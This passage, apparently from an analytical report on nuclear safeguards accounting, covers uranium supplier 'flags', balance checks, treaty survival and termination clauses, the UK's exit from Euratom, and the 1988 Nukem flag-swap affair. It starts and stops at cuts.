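| Stock before delivery | 2 tonnes Canadian-flagged, 8 unflagged | 8 tonnes Canadian-flagged, 2 unflagged |
| Delivery | 5 tonnes under the Canadian flag | 5 tonnes with no flag |
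| Uranium left in the plant | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Canadian-flagged balance | −3 tonnes | 8 tonnes |
| Unflagged balance | 8 tonnes | −3 tonnes |

In the first case, the customer treats 5 tonnes as Canadian-flagged although the plant had only 2 under that flag. Canada loses nothing, because its conditions temporarily cover more uranium than they should. In the second case, Canada's balance still shows 8 tonnes at a plant that has only 5. The other 3 tonnes have left without conditions, and if the customer used them for military purposes, the United States would have broken its promise to Canada.

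The second case is also harder to spot in American accounts, because they have no line for unflagged material and so show no negative number. A reviewer has to compare the flagged total, 8, with the physical stock, 5. In the British accounts, the shortage would appear as −3 under code N.

GAO found no rule against negative balances in the cooperation agreements or in the parts of the administrative arrangements that it read. US officials discouraged them in training sessions but had not written down when a plant could carry one or for how long, and some licensees told GAO they didn't know. Officials said no negative balance had lasted past a reconciliation since 2010, and that new edit checks would catch any that did. GAO could not confirm this, because some of the flag data in NMMSS included later revisions to the original entries. A database that kept the original entries and added dated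 corrections would have let GAO see what each balance had been at the time.

#### The agencies' response

GAO recommended that the agencies write guidance on negative balances and set up an automatic warning for when the country's stock of unflagged LEU runs low. Plants may need this LEU to cover a shortfall. The agencies neither accepted nor rejected either recommendation. The Energy Department replied to the one on guidance that NRC policy already required licensees to clear negative balances by the end of each reconciliation period, and that NNSA had no authority over commercial practice before the period ended. GAO answered that the department's own sites also needed guidance, since two of them had run negative balances.

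The NRC said it would consider the recommendation when it revised its reporting instructions. The 2020 edition of its transaction instructions has an appendix on exchanges, which the previous section described. A company that expects to deliver a flag before receiving it should ask the NRC to confirm in writing how long the shortfall may last.

NNSA considered the second recommendation closed because Congress already required it to update its uranium plan every two years. GAO accepted that this might be enough for now but still wanted an automatic warning, since the unflagged stock had fallen by about 10% in one year. GAO had the better argument, because a plan updated every two years can guide purchases, but a plant about to promise unflagged uranium needs to know whether any is available that week.

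### Australia's balance

Australia keeps the supplier's side of these accounts. ASNO's *Annual Report 2022–23* records 39 shipments of uranium concentrate in 2022. ASNO notified the IAEA and the authorities in the receiving country of each shipment, and those authorities confirmed its arrival. ASNO's *Output 1.3*, a chapter of its report for the previous year, records that the receiving authorities confirmed all 40 shipments in 2021.

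Physical checks support these messages. Transport permits require companies to inspect container seals at each port where the containers are unloaded or change ships. In March 2024, a driver carrying Australian concentrate abroad came back from a routine break to find a broken seal and an open container door. ASNO investigated with the regulatory authority, which assured ASNO that no material was missing.

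After the uranium arrives, ASNO relies mainly on yearly reports from its partners. It publishes the combined stock by category and lists the places that hold each category, counting the EU as one place.

| Category | End of 2021 (tonnes) | End of 2022 (tonnes) | End of 2023 (tonnes) | Where it was at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 143,508 | 146,554 | 150,546 | Canada, China, EU, Japan, Russia, South Korea, UK, US |
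| Natural uranium | 34,662 | 36,394 | 38,483 | Canada, China, EU, India, Japan, South Korea, UK, US |
| Uranium in enrichment plants | 30,342 | 29,594 | 27,932 | China, EU, Japan, UK, US |
| Low-enriched uranium | 20,553 | 21,012 | 21,547 | Canada, China, EU, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, UK, Ukraine, US |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 227 | 225 | 232 | As for low-enriched uranium, except Ukraine |
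| Separated plutonium | 1.5 | 11 | 11.1 | EU, Japan, UK |
| Published total | 229,293 | 233,780 | 238,741 | |

ASNO has since published its report for 2024–25, so anyone who needs a current balance should start there.

ASNO does not publish how much of the stock is in each country. Its regional figures cover movements during the year. In 2023 Australia supplied 2,119 tonnes of concentrate to the United States, 2,007 to Canada and 1,211 to Europe. Transfers to enrichment plants were 675 tonnes of uranium in Britain, 463 in the EU and 443 in the United States.

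India has appeared in the natural uranium row since at least the end of 2021, so it held some Australian-flagged uranium well before the July 2026 arrangement. The table doesn't show whether India reported its figure or Australia took it from its own export records.

For both 2021 and 2022, ASNO concluded that all Australian-flagged material had remained in peaceful use and that its partners had accounted for it satisfactorily. It based these conclusions on the partners' reports and other information they provided. ASNO officials also visit partner countries to reconcile accounts. The pandemic halted these visits, and ASNO held virtual meetings until May 2022, when its director general went to the United States and Canada.

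Much of this work is still manual. In 2023 ASNO began working with several partners to develop a common report format and a machine-readable version similar to the one states use to report to the IAEA. ASNO expects automation to reduce human error and make the reports more timely.

#### Testing the published figures

Readers can roughly check the published balance by adding each year's receipts to the previous year's total. Converters received 4,894 tonnes of Australian-flagged uranium in 2023. Adding that to the total at the end of 2022 gives 238,674 tonnes, 67 tonnes below the published total for 2023. The same sum for 2022, including a Canadian correction of 142 tonnes described below, is 30 tonnes below the published total. These gaps are less than 0.03% of the stock. But reactors consume some uranium every year, so the published totals should be slightly lower than these sums, not higher.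 Timing or small revisions could explain the difference, but ASNO does not publish a reconciliation of one year's balance with the next.

The check has to use deliveries to converters instead of exports, because some uranium is at sea when the year ends. Export figures are also in tonnes of U3O8, which is about 85% uranium by weight, so Australia's 5,338 tonnes of exports in 2023 contained about 4,530 tonnes of uranium.

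The proportions between categories look reasonable too. At the end of 2023 there were 7.0 tonnes of depleted uranium for each tonne of LEU. The enrichment equations in the earlier section give 7.1 tonnes of tails per tonne of product if a plant enriches natural uranium to 4% and leaves tails at 0.25%. Plutonium in irradiated fuel weighed 1.1% as much as the LEU, and spent fuel from ordinary reactors typically contains about 1% plutonium. Checking these ratios would reveal a large error in one category, but not a small diversion.

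However, the totals contain a mistake: the rows for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 10 tonnes more than the published totals, while those for 2021 agree within rounding. Separated plutonium rose by 9.5 tonnes in 2022, when the gap appeared, so ASNO may have updated that row without updating the sum. Ten tonnes is a tiny share of the 238,741-tonne total, most of which is depleted uranium, but it is equal to nearly all the separated plutonium in the table.

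### Two corrections

The rise in separated plutonium came from a correction, and the same annual report describes a second correction. Both fixed errors that the routine checks had missed for years.

The first correction concerned Canadian conversion plants, which lose a little uranium in processing. Canada overestimated these losses between 1999 and 2020, and each overestimate reduced Australia's balance by too much. After Canada obtained more accurate data, the two governments agreed to add 142 tonnes of natural uranium to the 2022 account. Canada confirmed that no material had gone missing.

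The error averaged about 6.5 tonnes a year over 22 years, so Australia's balance was missing a growing quantity of uranium that should have been under Australian conditions. Canadian converters received between 1,969 and 4,026 tonnes of Australian uranium a year from 2021 to 2023. At similar volumes, the yearly error would have been between 0.2% and 0.3%. Matching shipment and receipt reports could not have caught it, because those reports were correct. Checking against ASNO's estimates of process losses could easily have missed it too, because an error this small can fall within the uncertainty of those estimates.

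The other correction involved far less material, but it was plutonium. Britain had reported 9.5 tonnes of separated plutonium, stored at Sellafield, as plutonium in irradiated fuel. The difference matters because separated plutonium has already been through reprocessing. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount that could make a bomb, so this stock could make more than a thousand.

A check on the total weight of plutonium would have missed this error. Plutonium in irradiated fuel fell by only 2 tonnes in 2022, because new production offset most of the transfer to the separated category. Britain has now agreed to report the two categories independently. A supplier should insist on this from the start, since the terms for reprocessing and for using plutonium depend on which category it is in.

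ASNO's conclusion for 2022 appears in the same report as both corrections. The conclusion is compatible with them if "satisfactorily" allows for errors that partners find, explain and correct. But the accounts had been wrong for years before the corrections, so the conclusion offers less assurance than a reader might take from it alone.

### What stays unpublished

Australian anti-nuclear campaigners have long complained that ASNO does not publish how much flagged plutonium each country has separated and stockpiled. They also want it to disclose accounting discrepancies, including the amounts, the countries and the reasons. ASNO has replied that its partners regard the quantities in each country as confidential.

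That answer is reasonable for fresh fuel and natural uranium, since a national figure may reveal the stocks of one or two companies. It is much less convincing for British plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports that Britain declared 140.9 tonnes of separated plutonium, including 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium. It also gives the amounts belonging to Japan (21.7 tonnes) and Italy (1.6 tonnes). ONR's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom* breaks down the national stock further, listing 137.5 tonnes in stores at reprocessing plants. Neither source divides its figures by flag, and Australian-flagged plutonium may belong to a British, Japanese or other owner.

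Outsiders can already estimate the British amount. At the end of 2021, ASNO listed 1.5 tonnes of separated plutonium in the EU and Japan. A year later it added Britain to the list, and the total rose to 11 tonnes. If the other two holdings barely changed, about 9.5 tonnes were in Britain, or roughly 7% of the country's separated plutonium. Publishing the exact figure would reveal little more and let the public check it.

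The critics have a stronger case on discrepancies, though ASNO has disclosed more than their complaint suggests. For Canada, it published the amount, period and cause, and for Britain, the cause but not the amount. Within Australia, it reports the differences between book and physical inventories for each material balance area. Most of these differences come from remeasuring small batches at universities and research institutes. ASNO publishes no similar yearly list for partner countries, so readers learn about a discrepancy there only if it chooses to describe it. A single worldwide figure for gains, losses and corrections in each category would meet much of the complaint without revealing any company's stock.

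Russia is the hardest case for outsiders to assess. It holds Australian-flagged depleted uranium, although Australia has banned transfers there since 2014. The IAEA inspects only selected Russian facilities, and critics said in 2008 that it had made no inspections since 2001. Where inspections are this limited, confidence in the accounts depends more on the partner's own report, which strengthens the case for publishing how that report compares with Australia's records.

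### Telling sound accounts from unsound ones

A reviewer should expect some errors, because plants weigh material with imperfect instruments and people make typing mistakes. If an account never needs correcting, it may be because nobody checks it.

| Where to look | Sound accounts | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Balance for each flag | Opening stock plus recorded changes equals closing stock | An unexplained line that makes the total fit |
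| Flagged weight against physical stock | The flagged weight, counting each kilogram once, stays within the stock all year | It fits only on the inventory date |
| Measured differences | Small gains and small losses | Always zero, or always in the same direction |
| Estimated losses | The operator regularly tests them against measurements | The same percentage for many years |
| Corrections | A dated entry with a cause, and the original still on file | A new figure in place of the old one |
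| Categories | Proportions that fit the industrial process | Enriched uranium increases but tails do not |
| Outside evidence | Records that someone else made independently | Two reports copied from one document |

Checking that expected changes appear is as useful as checking changes that look odd. Fuel containing Australian-flagged uranium first went to Ukraine in April 2021, and by the end of 2023 Ukraine was listed in the LEU row but not yet in either plutonium row. That is plausible, since fuel usually stays in a reactor for several years and operators may not record its plutonium until they unload it. If Ukraine were still missing from the plutonium rows several years later, ASNO should ask why.

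A reviewer with access to the files can trace a sample of entries in both directions. Following twenty of the supplier's export notices to a plant's books will reveal missing flags, and tracing twenty flagged entries at the plant back to the notices will reveal flags that have no basis or name the wrong country. The reviewer should also record how long each error lasted and who found it, because a plant that finds its own mistakes within a month is in better shape than one that makes fewer mistakes but waits for an auditor to find them.

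## Keeping the conditions when an agreement ends or a party changes

Cooperation agreements typically run for about 30 years, but a cylinder of depleted uranium can stay in storage much longer. To keep its flag valid, governments list the few events that end an obligation and leave out the agreement's expiry.

### What ends an obligation

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2023) is the text of Britain's treaty with Canada, in force since 31 December 2020. Under Article IX, nuclear material stays under the treaty until one of three things happens:

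- The holder sends it to a third country in line with the treaty's consent rules.
- It becomes unusable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or nobody can practicably recover it.
- The two governments agree in writing to release it.

If the IAEA has determined that material is unusable, Britain and Canada accept its finding. Otherwise, their authorities decide together, using the IAEA's principles. Traces of uranium in process waste might count as unusable, but depleted uranium in storage generally would not, because a plant can still enrich it or put it into fuel. This helps explain why depleted uranium accumulates in suppliers' accounts and makes up more than 60% of Australia's balance.

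Technology has a stricter rule. It stays under the treaty until both governments agree otherwise, presumably because a country that sends a copy abroad still has the original.

The US–Euratom treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996), has similar grounds in different wording. Article 5 covers retransfer and loss of usability, and leaves the decision method to the unpublished administrative arrangement. Article 9 adds procedures for removing material from the agreement, including flag exchanges across borders.

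The difference in wording matters if someone ships material without permission. Under the Canadian treaty, only a transfer that follows the consent rules ends the obligation, so Britain would remain answerable to Canada for uranium that left illegally. Article 5 of the US–Euratom treaty refers to items retransferred beyond the receiving party's jurisdiction, without mentioning consent. The parties must still determine that this has happened, and the United States could refuse to accept that an unauthorised shipment ends the obligation, but the Canadian treaty settles this in advance.

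### What outlives the agreement

Both treaties have survival clauses, which keep some conditions in force after the treaty ends. In the Canadian treaty, termination or suspension "does not release the Parties from obligations under Articles V to XV" for items that were under the treaty while it was in force. The US–Euratom treaty lists fewer provisions that "shall continue in effect" automatically and leaves the rest to negotiation.

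| | UK–Canada | US–Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Initial term | 30 years from 31 December 2020 | 30 years from 12 April 1996 |
| After that | Ten-year periods | Five-year periods |
| Notice needed to end it | Six months before a period ends | Six months before a period ends |
| Conditions that survive automatically | Peaceful use, safeguards, security, retransfer, enrichment, reprocessing | Peaceful use, safeguards, physical protection, retransfer |
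| Conditions left to negotiation | None | Enrichment, reprocessing, and storage of plutonium and HEU, among others |
| Annual inventory list | Survives | Not among the provisions that survive automatically |
| Right to demand material back | Survives | Survives automatically for no material; a fallback covers older stock |

If either side gives notice to end the US–Euratom treaty, the two must start consulting within a month on which further conditions will continue. If they cannot agree, the terms on enrichment, reprocessing, storage and return continue for a quantity of material equal to the stock inherited from earlier agreements, but only as far as those agreements covered it. An arbitral tribunal decides everything else. If it rules that the other conditions lapse, either side may demand its material back at fair market value. The treaty stays in force until the two sides agree or the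 tribunal rules.

This procedure protects Euratom as well as the United States. If the article on reprocessing lapsed, European plants would lose their advance permission to reprocess in listed facilities, and American officials would lose the rule limiting reprocessing to those facilities. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle.

The Canadian treaty is simpler, and safer for accounting because the duty to send an annual inventory survives termination. Without that duty, Canada would have conditions on material but no regular figures for it. One weakness is that the article on binding arbitration does not survive, so a dispute after termination might have no agreed arbiter.

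The other weakness is that the survival clause may not cover plutonium formed after the treaty ends. Suppose a British reactor is burning Canadian-flagged fuel at that point. The clause covers material that was under the treaty while it was in force, and plutonium formed a year later would not have been. The rule that extends conditions to such products is in Article IV, which does not survive. Canada could argue that the parties plainly meant the conditions to follow the fuel, and that would probably be the better reading. The US–Euratom agreement avoids this dispute because its surviving article on peaceful use covers material "produced through the use of" the items supplied. A government drafting a new agreement should include that phrase in its survival clause.

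American law requires nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to guarantee that safeguards on the supplied material and equipment continue in perpetuity (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, Congressional Research Service, 2026). The president can exempt an agreement from this requirement, but all agreements now in force meet the standard requirements, apart from the exemptions that Congress made for India.

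### If IAEA safeguards lapse

Fall-back safeguards are the inspections and accounts that replace the IAEA's if it stops applying them. Under the Canadian treaty, if the IAEA is not administering safeguards "for any reason or at any time", the country holding the material must arrange a replacement without delay. The replacement must satisfy both governments, follow IAEA principles and give equivalent reassurance.

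Under the US–Euratom treaty, Euratom must first seek a new agreement with the IAEA that is as effective as the old one and covers as much. If it cannot get one, it must assure the United States that its own inspectors are providing equivalent safeguards. If the inspectors cannot provide them, the two sides must immediately set up a joint arrangement. For material in the United States, which has no regional inspectorate like Euratom's, the joint arrangement is the next step after seeking a new IAEA agreement.

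These clauses also survive termination, so a government can't escape inspection by ending first the cooperation agreement and then its agreement with the IAEA.

A supplier's last resort is to demand the material back. After consultations, Canada and Britain can each do this if the other breaks the main conditions or repudiates its IAEA safeguards. The American right against Euratom is narrower. It arises if Euratom or a member state ends a safeguards agreement without an equivalent replacement, or if a member state without recognised nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device. A French explosion would trigger the right only if it used an item covered by the treaty. Using flagged uranium in a French naval reactor would break the ban on military use and let the United States suspend or end cooperation, but it would not by itself trigger the right of return.

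### Britain leaves Euratom

Before Britain left Euratom, most of the supplier conditions on its nuclear material came from Euratom's agreements. The US–Euratom treaty defines Euratom's territory as wherever the Euratom Treaty applies. When the Euratom Treaty stopped applying in Britain, flagged uranium there was no longer in Euratom's territory, even though it had not moved. Nobody had retransferred it, so the usual procedure for handing over a flag did not apply. The US–Euratom treaty replaces the American nuclear supply agreements of countries that join Euratom, but none of its articles deals with a country that leaves.

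Britain signed three new agreements in 2018 to take over the largest groups of flags. The American and Canadian agreements entered into force on 31 December 2020.

| British code | Agreement behind it before | Agreement or rule behind it now |
|---|---|---|
| A | US–Euratom | UK–US, signed 4 May 2018 |
| C | Canada–Euratom | UK–Canada, signed 2 November 2018 |
| S | Australia–Euratom | UK–Australia, signed 21 August 2018 |
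| D | US–Euratom and Canada–Euratom | UK–US and UK–Canada |
| T | US–Euratom and Australia–Euratom | UK–US and UK–Australia |
| P | Other Euratom agreements and supply contracts | Britain's 2019 safeguards regulations, among other sources |

Codes D and T each depended on two new agreements. If the American agreement had been ready but the Canadian one late, uranium under code D would have kept its American conditions, but its Canadian conditions would have had no current British treaty behind them.

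#### Taking over the existing stock

Britain's treaty with Canada covers existing nuclear material if it was under the Canada–Euratom agreement, originated in one country's territory or under its control, and was in the other country on the day the new treaty took effect. The two governments then had to draw up an inventory. The treaty also names Britain's new IAEA safeguards agreement, which was to start when the three-way agreement with Euratom and the IAEA ended, so that inspections would not lapse.

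The treaty doesn't define "originated", so it is unclear whether the word covers Namibian uranium that gained a Canadian flag at a conversion plant in Ontario. It does if the word refers to where the Canadian conditions began, but not if it refers to where the uranium was mined. Another paragraph lets the governments add items to the list in writing, so they could avoid the question by listing the uranium.

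Material that was in France that day stayed under the Canada–Euratom agreement. If natural uranium, depleted uranium or LEU from that stock later goes to Britain, the new treaty covers it on receipt, as long as the sender has identified it as covered by an agreement with Canada. Britain and Canada waive their usual exchange of notices for these shipments, but not for plutonium or HEU.

#### Older promises to other countries

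Britain did not replace some of Euratom's agreements with suppliers. The 2019 regulations require operators to keep identifying material that entered Britain before the changeover under Euratom's agreements with Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. Operators must also keep identifying material covered by conditions in their earlier supply contracts under the Euratom Treaty. According to the UK government, Britain still fulfils these obligations for items that were in the country when the transition period ended.

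None of those five countries is among Britain's eleven treaty partners, so their conditions depend heavily on British regulations, which Britain can amend alone. Changing the Canadian terms, by contrast, requires Canada's agreement. The five countries also share code P, but operators must identify each obligation separately, so an operator with both Kazakh and Ukrainian obligations needs its own record of which is which.

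#### Carrying over the codes

The regulations required operators to give ONR an initial book inventory marked by obligation, which became the opening balance for the British accounts. The letters marking each obligation probably changed little, since the European Commission's 2005 sample entries already used A, C, S and P. The UK government's guidance does not describe how operators converted the entries.

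Euratom's accounts for a supplier covered Britain and the rest of the EU together, so someone had to split one balance in two. The simplest test is whether the British and remaining EU balances on the first day after the split add up to the old total for each category. Checking only the total weight across all categories would miss an error like Britain's misclassified plutonium.

### The US–Euratom term that ended in April 2026

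The US–Euratom treaty's initial 30-year term ended on 12 April 2026. Under Article 14, it then continues for five-year periods unless one side gives six months' written notice. To end it in April 2026, the United States or Euratom would have had to give notice by about 12 October 2025. If neither did, the treaty runs until April 2031.

The official lists can mislead a reader who looks only at the dates. The catalogue entry for the Official Journal's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) gives 11 April 2026 as the end of validity, though it refers to Article 14. In July 2025 the Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* gave the end date as 12 April 2026 "with rolling 5-year extensions". Kerr and Nikitin updated their list in September 2026, almost five months after that date, and still included the agreement, with the same date and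 automatic renewals. They recorded no termination.

An agreement can remain in force after the end date in these lists. The Department of Energy counts the agreements with Morocco and Turkey as in force, although their listed terms ended in 2021 and 2023, because both renew automatically.

The evidence therefore points strongly to an automatic extension to 2031. Neither list includes an explicit statement that no one gave notice, so a company whose financing or contract depends on the extension should get written confirmation from the European Commission. Even if one side had given notice, no uranium would have been freed from its conditions in April. The conditions on peaceful use, safeguards, retransfer and physical protection would have continued regardless, and the treaty would have stayed in force until the two sides had settled which other provisions would continue.

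Under the extension, American flags stay on the same material in the EU, with the same legal basis. Operators should keep reporting them as before. Advance permission to reprocess in listed facilities and to exchange flags inside the EU also continues, unless the two sides have changed those terms separately. The next deadline for notice is in October 2030.

The previous renewal left a gap. According to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council concerning the conclusion of an Agreement*, the main earlier agreement was due to expire on 31 December 1995, more than three months before its replacement took effect. The new treaty applied its terms to the old stock from the date the earlier agreements ended. This closed the gap on paper, but only after the fact, so automatic renewal is a better safeguard.

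Several other American agreements reach the end of a term soon, and not all renew themselves.

| Partner | End of term | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 16 October 2027 | Extension if both sides agree |
| Switzerland | 23 June 2028 | Automatic five-year periods |
| Ukraine | 28 May 2029 | No renewal terms |
| Brazil | 15 September 2029 | Extension if both sides agree |
| Kazakhstan | 5 November 2029 | No renewal terms |
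| Canada | 1 January 2030 | Automatic five-year periods |

Where an agreement has no renewal terms, the governments have to negotiate a new one, and the president must submit it to Congress for a review lasting 90 days of continuous session. If the new agreement is not in place when the old one ends, the safeguards on material already supplied continue, but the United States cannot export new reactor fuel, because US law requires an agreement for those exports. Kerr and Nikitin give 2035 as the end of South Korea's term and the Department of Energy gives 2040, so anyone planning around these dates should check the treaty as well as the lists.

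### Handing the flag to a third country

When the first customer transfers flagged material to another country with the supplier's consent, the customer's obligation ends and the recipient's begins. The supplier's conditions continue under a different treaty.

The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2018) is a notice of one such transfer. "Subsequent arrangement" is the American legal term for an approval under an existing cooperation agreement. Cameco had obtained US-flagged uranium from its Crow Butte operation under an American export licence. It wanted to send 250 tonnes of this uranium, as about 370 tonnes of UF6, from Port Hope in Ontario to Urenco's plant at Capenhurst in Britain for enrichment.

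The uranium was in Canada under the US–Canada agreement, so Cameco could not send it to Britain without American consent. On 1 August 2018 an official determined that the transfer would not be "inimical to the common defense and security", the test in US law. The notice appeared on 30 August, and the approval could take effect no sooner than 15 days later. The notice cites both the Canadian and Euratom agreements because the Euratom agreement still covered Britain.

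The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2020) covers the transfer of 1,500 tonnes of US-flagged natural uranium from Port Hope to Urenco plants in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. It states that the material becomes subject to the US–Euratom agreement on transfer. Less than six months later, the part still in Britain needed another legal basis.

If Urenco enriched all 250 tonnes of the 2018 consignment to 4.5% and left tails at 0.25%, it would have produced about 27 tonnes of enriched uranium and 223 tonnes of depleted uranium. Any of that depleted uranium still at Capenhurst at the end of 2020 would have come under a third agreement, after the Canadian and Euratom ones, and American conditions would have applied throughout.

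Spent fuel needs closer review. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) covers the transfer of 186 spent fuel assemblies from Australia's OPAL reactor to the La Hague plant in France for reprocessing. The assemblies contained about 425 kg of US-flagged LEU and 4 kg of US-flagged plutonium. That is about half the amount of plutonium the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. For this transfer, the department also had to send Congress a report, wait 15 days of continuous session and judge that the risk of proliferation would not rise significantly.

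The French company Orano takes ownership of the recovered uranium and plutonium. The holder must either put the plutonium into fuel for civilian power plants in France or elsewhere in the EU, or dispose of it on terms acceptable to the United States. Australia gives up the material and its responsibility for it, but the American condition still applies to the plutonium after Orano takes ownership.

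Approving every shipment this way would be slow, so agreements also allow general consent. Britain and Canada permit each other to pass on natural uranium, depleted uranium and LEU to countries they have both named, if an agreement with the original supplier then covers the material. The US–Euratom treaty also uses lists of approved countries. For US-flagged items leaving the EU, a listed country must have its own agreement with the United States, but it can be listed before confirming that it will apply that agreement. An exporter should get this confirmation before shipping, or the sending government may remove the flag from its accounts before the receiving government has added it.

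### When the supplier stops trading

Australia's 2014 ban on uranium transfers to Russia meets none of the usual grounds for ending an obligation. The flagged depleted uranium is still in Russia, a plant could still use it, and Australia has not released it, as its listing in ASNO's published balance shows.

Even without inspectors, Australia can learn something about this stock from Russia's reports. With no new shipments, the quantity should stay constant apart from losses and any transfers Australia has approved. If Russia re-enriched the tails, flagged natural or low-enriched uranium should appear in its account, and the quantity of depleted uranium should fall. Unchanged reports would be equally consistent with cylinders left in storage and with an official copying the previous year's figure. ASNO does not say whether Russia has sent a report every year since the ban.

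What Australia can demand depends on its treaty with Russia. Canada's treaty with Britain is a strong example because the annual inventory, the duty to consult, the consent rules and the right of return all remain in force if cooperation is suspended. Even so, its protection is limited in a recognised nuclear-weapon state, because it requires safeguards consistent with each country's international obligations, with verification "if required". If the IAEA did not visit a particular store, a supplier could not easily argue that safeguards had lapsed and that fall-back safeguards should apply.

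Getting the uranium back would be difficult. Australia would need Russian cooperation to ship it, and somewhere to put material that has little value as fuel. It has already used its main commercial sanction, stopping deliveries. A yearly balance by category, with an explanation of every change, is a more realistic demand. A government considering a trade ban should ask for an up-to-date balance before announcing the ban, while the other side still has a reason to answer.

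The United States has kept its treaty with Russia despite banning Russian LEU. Kerr and Nikitin list the treaty as running until January 2041, so American conditions on anything supplied under it still rest on a treaty in force. The treaty has no renewal terms, so from 2041 those conditions will depend on a survival clause unless the two governments negotiate a replacement.

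## Judging whether the flag restrains military use

A supplier that puts a flag on its uranium might be making any of three claims:

- None of the atoms it sold will end up in a weapon.
- A quantity equal to what it sold will stay in peaceful use.
- Its sales will not help a weapons programme.

The phrase "peaceful use only" fits all three, so they are easy to confuse, but flag accounting supports only the claim about quantity.

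It cannot support the claim about atoms. In the conversion plant described at the start, 75 tonnes from Australian mines went to other customers with no Australian conditions attached. If one of those customers had been a weapons programme, it would have received Australian atoms without anyone breaking a promise to Australia. A supplier could rule this out only if its customers processed its uranium in separate plants.

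The accounts exist to support the claim about quantity. They can support it only as well as the partners' reports allow, so errors and unpublished discrepancies weaken the claim. The claim about helping a weapons programme depends on how the buyer uses its unflagged uranium, which the reports to suppliers do not cover.

### The Nukem affair

In the winter of 1987–88, Germans were already arguing about a scandal involving Nukem, a nuclear fuel company in Hanau, West Germany, and the transport company Transnuklear. The scandal concerned bribes to operators of nuclear plants and falsely declared drums of waste. There were also suspicions that someone had diverted nuclear material to Pakistan and Libya. According to The Press' *Nuclear nerves jangle* (1988), the chemicals firm Degussa, one of Nukem's main shareholders, took charge of Nukem on 18 January.

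The magazine Der Spiegel then reported that companies had been swapping flags. A later Australian Senate committee report lists the allegations and the reply by John Kerin, the minister responsible for energy.

| Der Spiegel's allegation | Kerin's reply |
|---|---|
| Companies had swapped flags between Australian-flagged material and material of other origins | The case in question met the conditions of Australia's agreement with Euratom |
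| Euratom and Nukem had set out to avoid Australia's controls, especially its consent to enrichment above 20% | The uranium enriched above 20% was under US safeguards after an exchange, and an equivalent amount stayed under Australian safeguards |
| Australia opposed changing labels and required special approvals, which the companies had not obtained | That policy concerned exchanges across Euratom's border, and this one took place inside it |
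| Euratom was laundering South African uranium by swapping labels | Euratom was free to buy South African or Namibian uranium and use it in internal exchanges |
| Someone had swapped Australian-flagged material for "phantom" material | Nobody had substantiated this |

The allegation about consent is the most serious. Suppose a plant wants to enrich 100 kg of Australian-flagged uranium from 4% to 90%, which requires Australia's consent. If the plant first exchanges flags with a holder of 100 kg of US-flagged uranium at 4%, its uranium comes under American conditions instead, and it can make about 4.2 kg of HEU without asking Australia. Australia still has 100 kg at 4% under its flag, in another plant, which has not been enriched further.

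Kerin's defence works only if the exchange came before the enrichment. If the plant enriched the uranium first, it would have needed Australia's consent before it started. A later exchange could not have repaired the breach because Australia did not allow exchanges between material categories, even though the 4.2 kg contains as much uranium-235 as 94 kg at 4%. The committee's summary of Kerin's reply gives no dates or weights.

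#### The argument in Bonn

The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 11/63* (1988) records a debate on the swaps on 2 March 1988. Gröbl, the junior environment minister, said the exchanges were legal, had broken no agreement with Australia and made no difference to Euratom's inspections. Probst, from the research ministry, gave the example of a fuel maker with 80% Canadian and 20% Australian uranium. It could exchange flags with another company to put all its uranium under the Canadian flag without transporting any. He compared this to taking flour to a baker and getting back bread made from the common supply.

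Opposition members replied that some of the swaps had taken place between sites in Hanau less than two kilometres apart, so they saved hardly any transport. Weiss, a Green, asked why anyone had needed a swap if Australia had agreed to the enrichment, and said that if Australia hadn't agreed, the swap looked like a way of deceiving it. Gröbl answered that Euratom's understandings with Australia, Canada and the United States had settled such matters.

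Baum, a liberal from the governing coalition, came closer to an explanation when he asked whether Australia's limit applied to an amount of uranium or to a particular lot. Under the equivalence principle, it applies to an amount. Australia had accepted exchanges within Euratom in general, so, according to Kerin, nobody had to ask it about this one. The company still needed the exchange because the 20% limit applied to whichever uranium carried the Australian flag.

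The debate also confused flags with origins. Its official title referred to false certificates of origin, and Weiss spoke of papers changed so that the United States would accept South African uranium it did not want or could not legally take. A flag exchange does not change the recorded origin. If someone also altered the origin to evade a trade ban, that was a separate act, and Euratom's freedom to buy South African uranium, which Kerin cited, does not excuse it.

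Not everyone shared the government's confidence. Soell, a Social Democrat, cited a November 1987 letter, quoted in Der Spiegel, in which the Euratom Supply Agency acknowledged that people had sometimes questioned whether such exchanges were legal. He added that Australia had told its ambassador to ask about their legal basis. The environment minister, Töpfer, had sent an official to the agency in Brussels, and the official came back satisfied that the swaps were no reason to doubt the company's reliability.

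#### What the inquiries covered

Early inquiries found no sign of diversion. An NRC official reported that the European and IAEA officials he or she consulted all saw irregularities only in the handling of low-level waste. Nobody had produced evidence for the stories about Libya and Pakistan, though several investigations were still under way. In a written answer of 1 March in Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, a minister said that a joint inspection by Euratom and the IAEA had also found no evidence of a failure by Euratom.

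These findings answer the allegation that material had gone missing. They are little evidence about the flag swaps, because a swap can avoid the need for a supplier's consent without moving any uranium.

The Senate committee returned to the affair in 1997. Friends of the Earth Sydney had told it that "actual atoms of Australian uranium" were being used in the French and British weapons cycles, through the equivalence principle and the Euratom pool. The government authorities did not accept this. The committee concluded that it would need "a good deal more evidence" before it could call the equivalence principle a loophole that let Australian-flagged material into military programmes.

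The committee and the campaigners were discussing different things. An atom leaves the Australian-flagged stock once its flag moves to another lot, so all the flagged material could have stayed in peaceful use while some Australian atoms went into weapons. Proving or disproving the campaigners' claim would require plant records showing whether civil and military uranium had mixed, and flag accounts do not contain that information.

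Several facts about the affair remain open in the public record:

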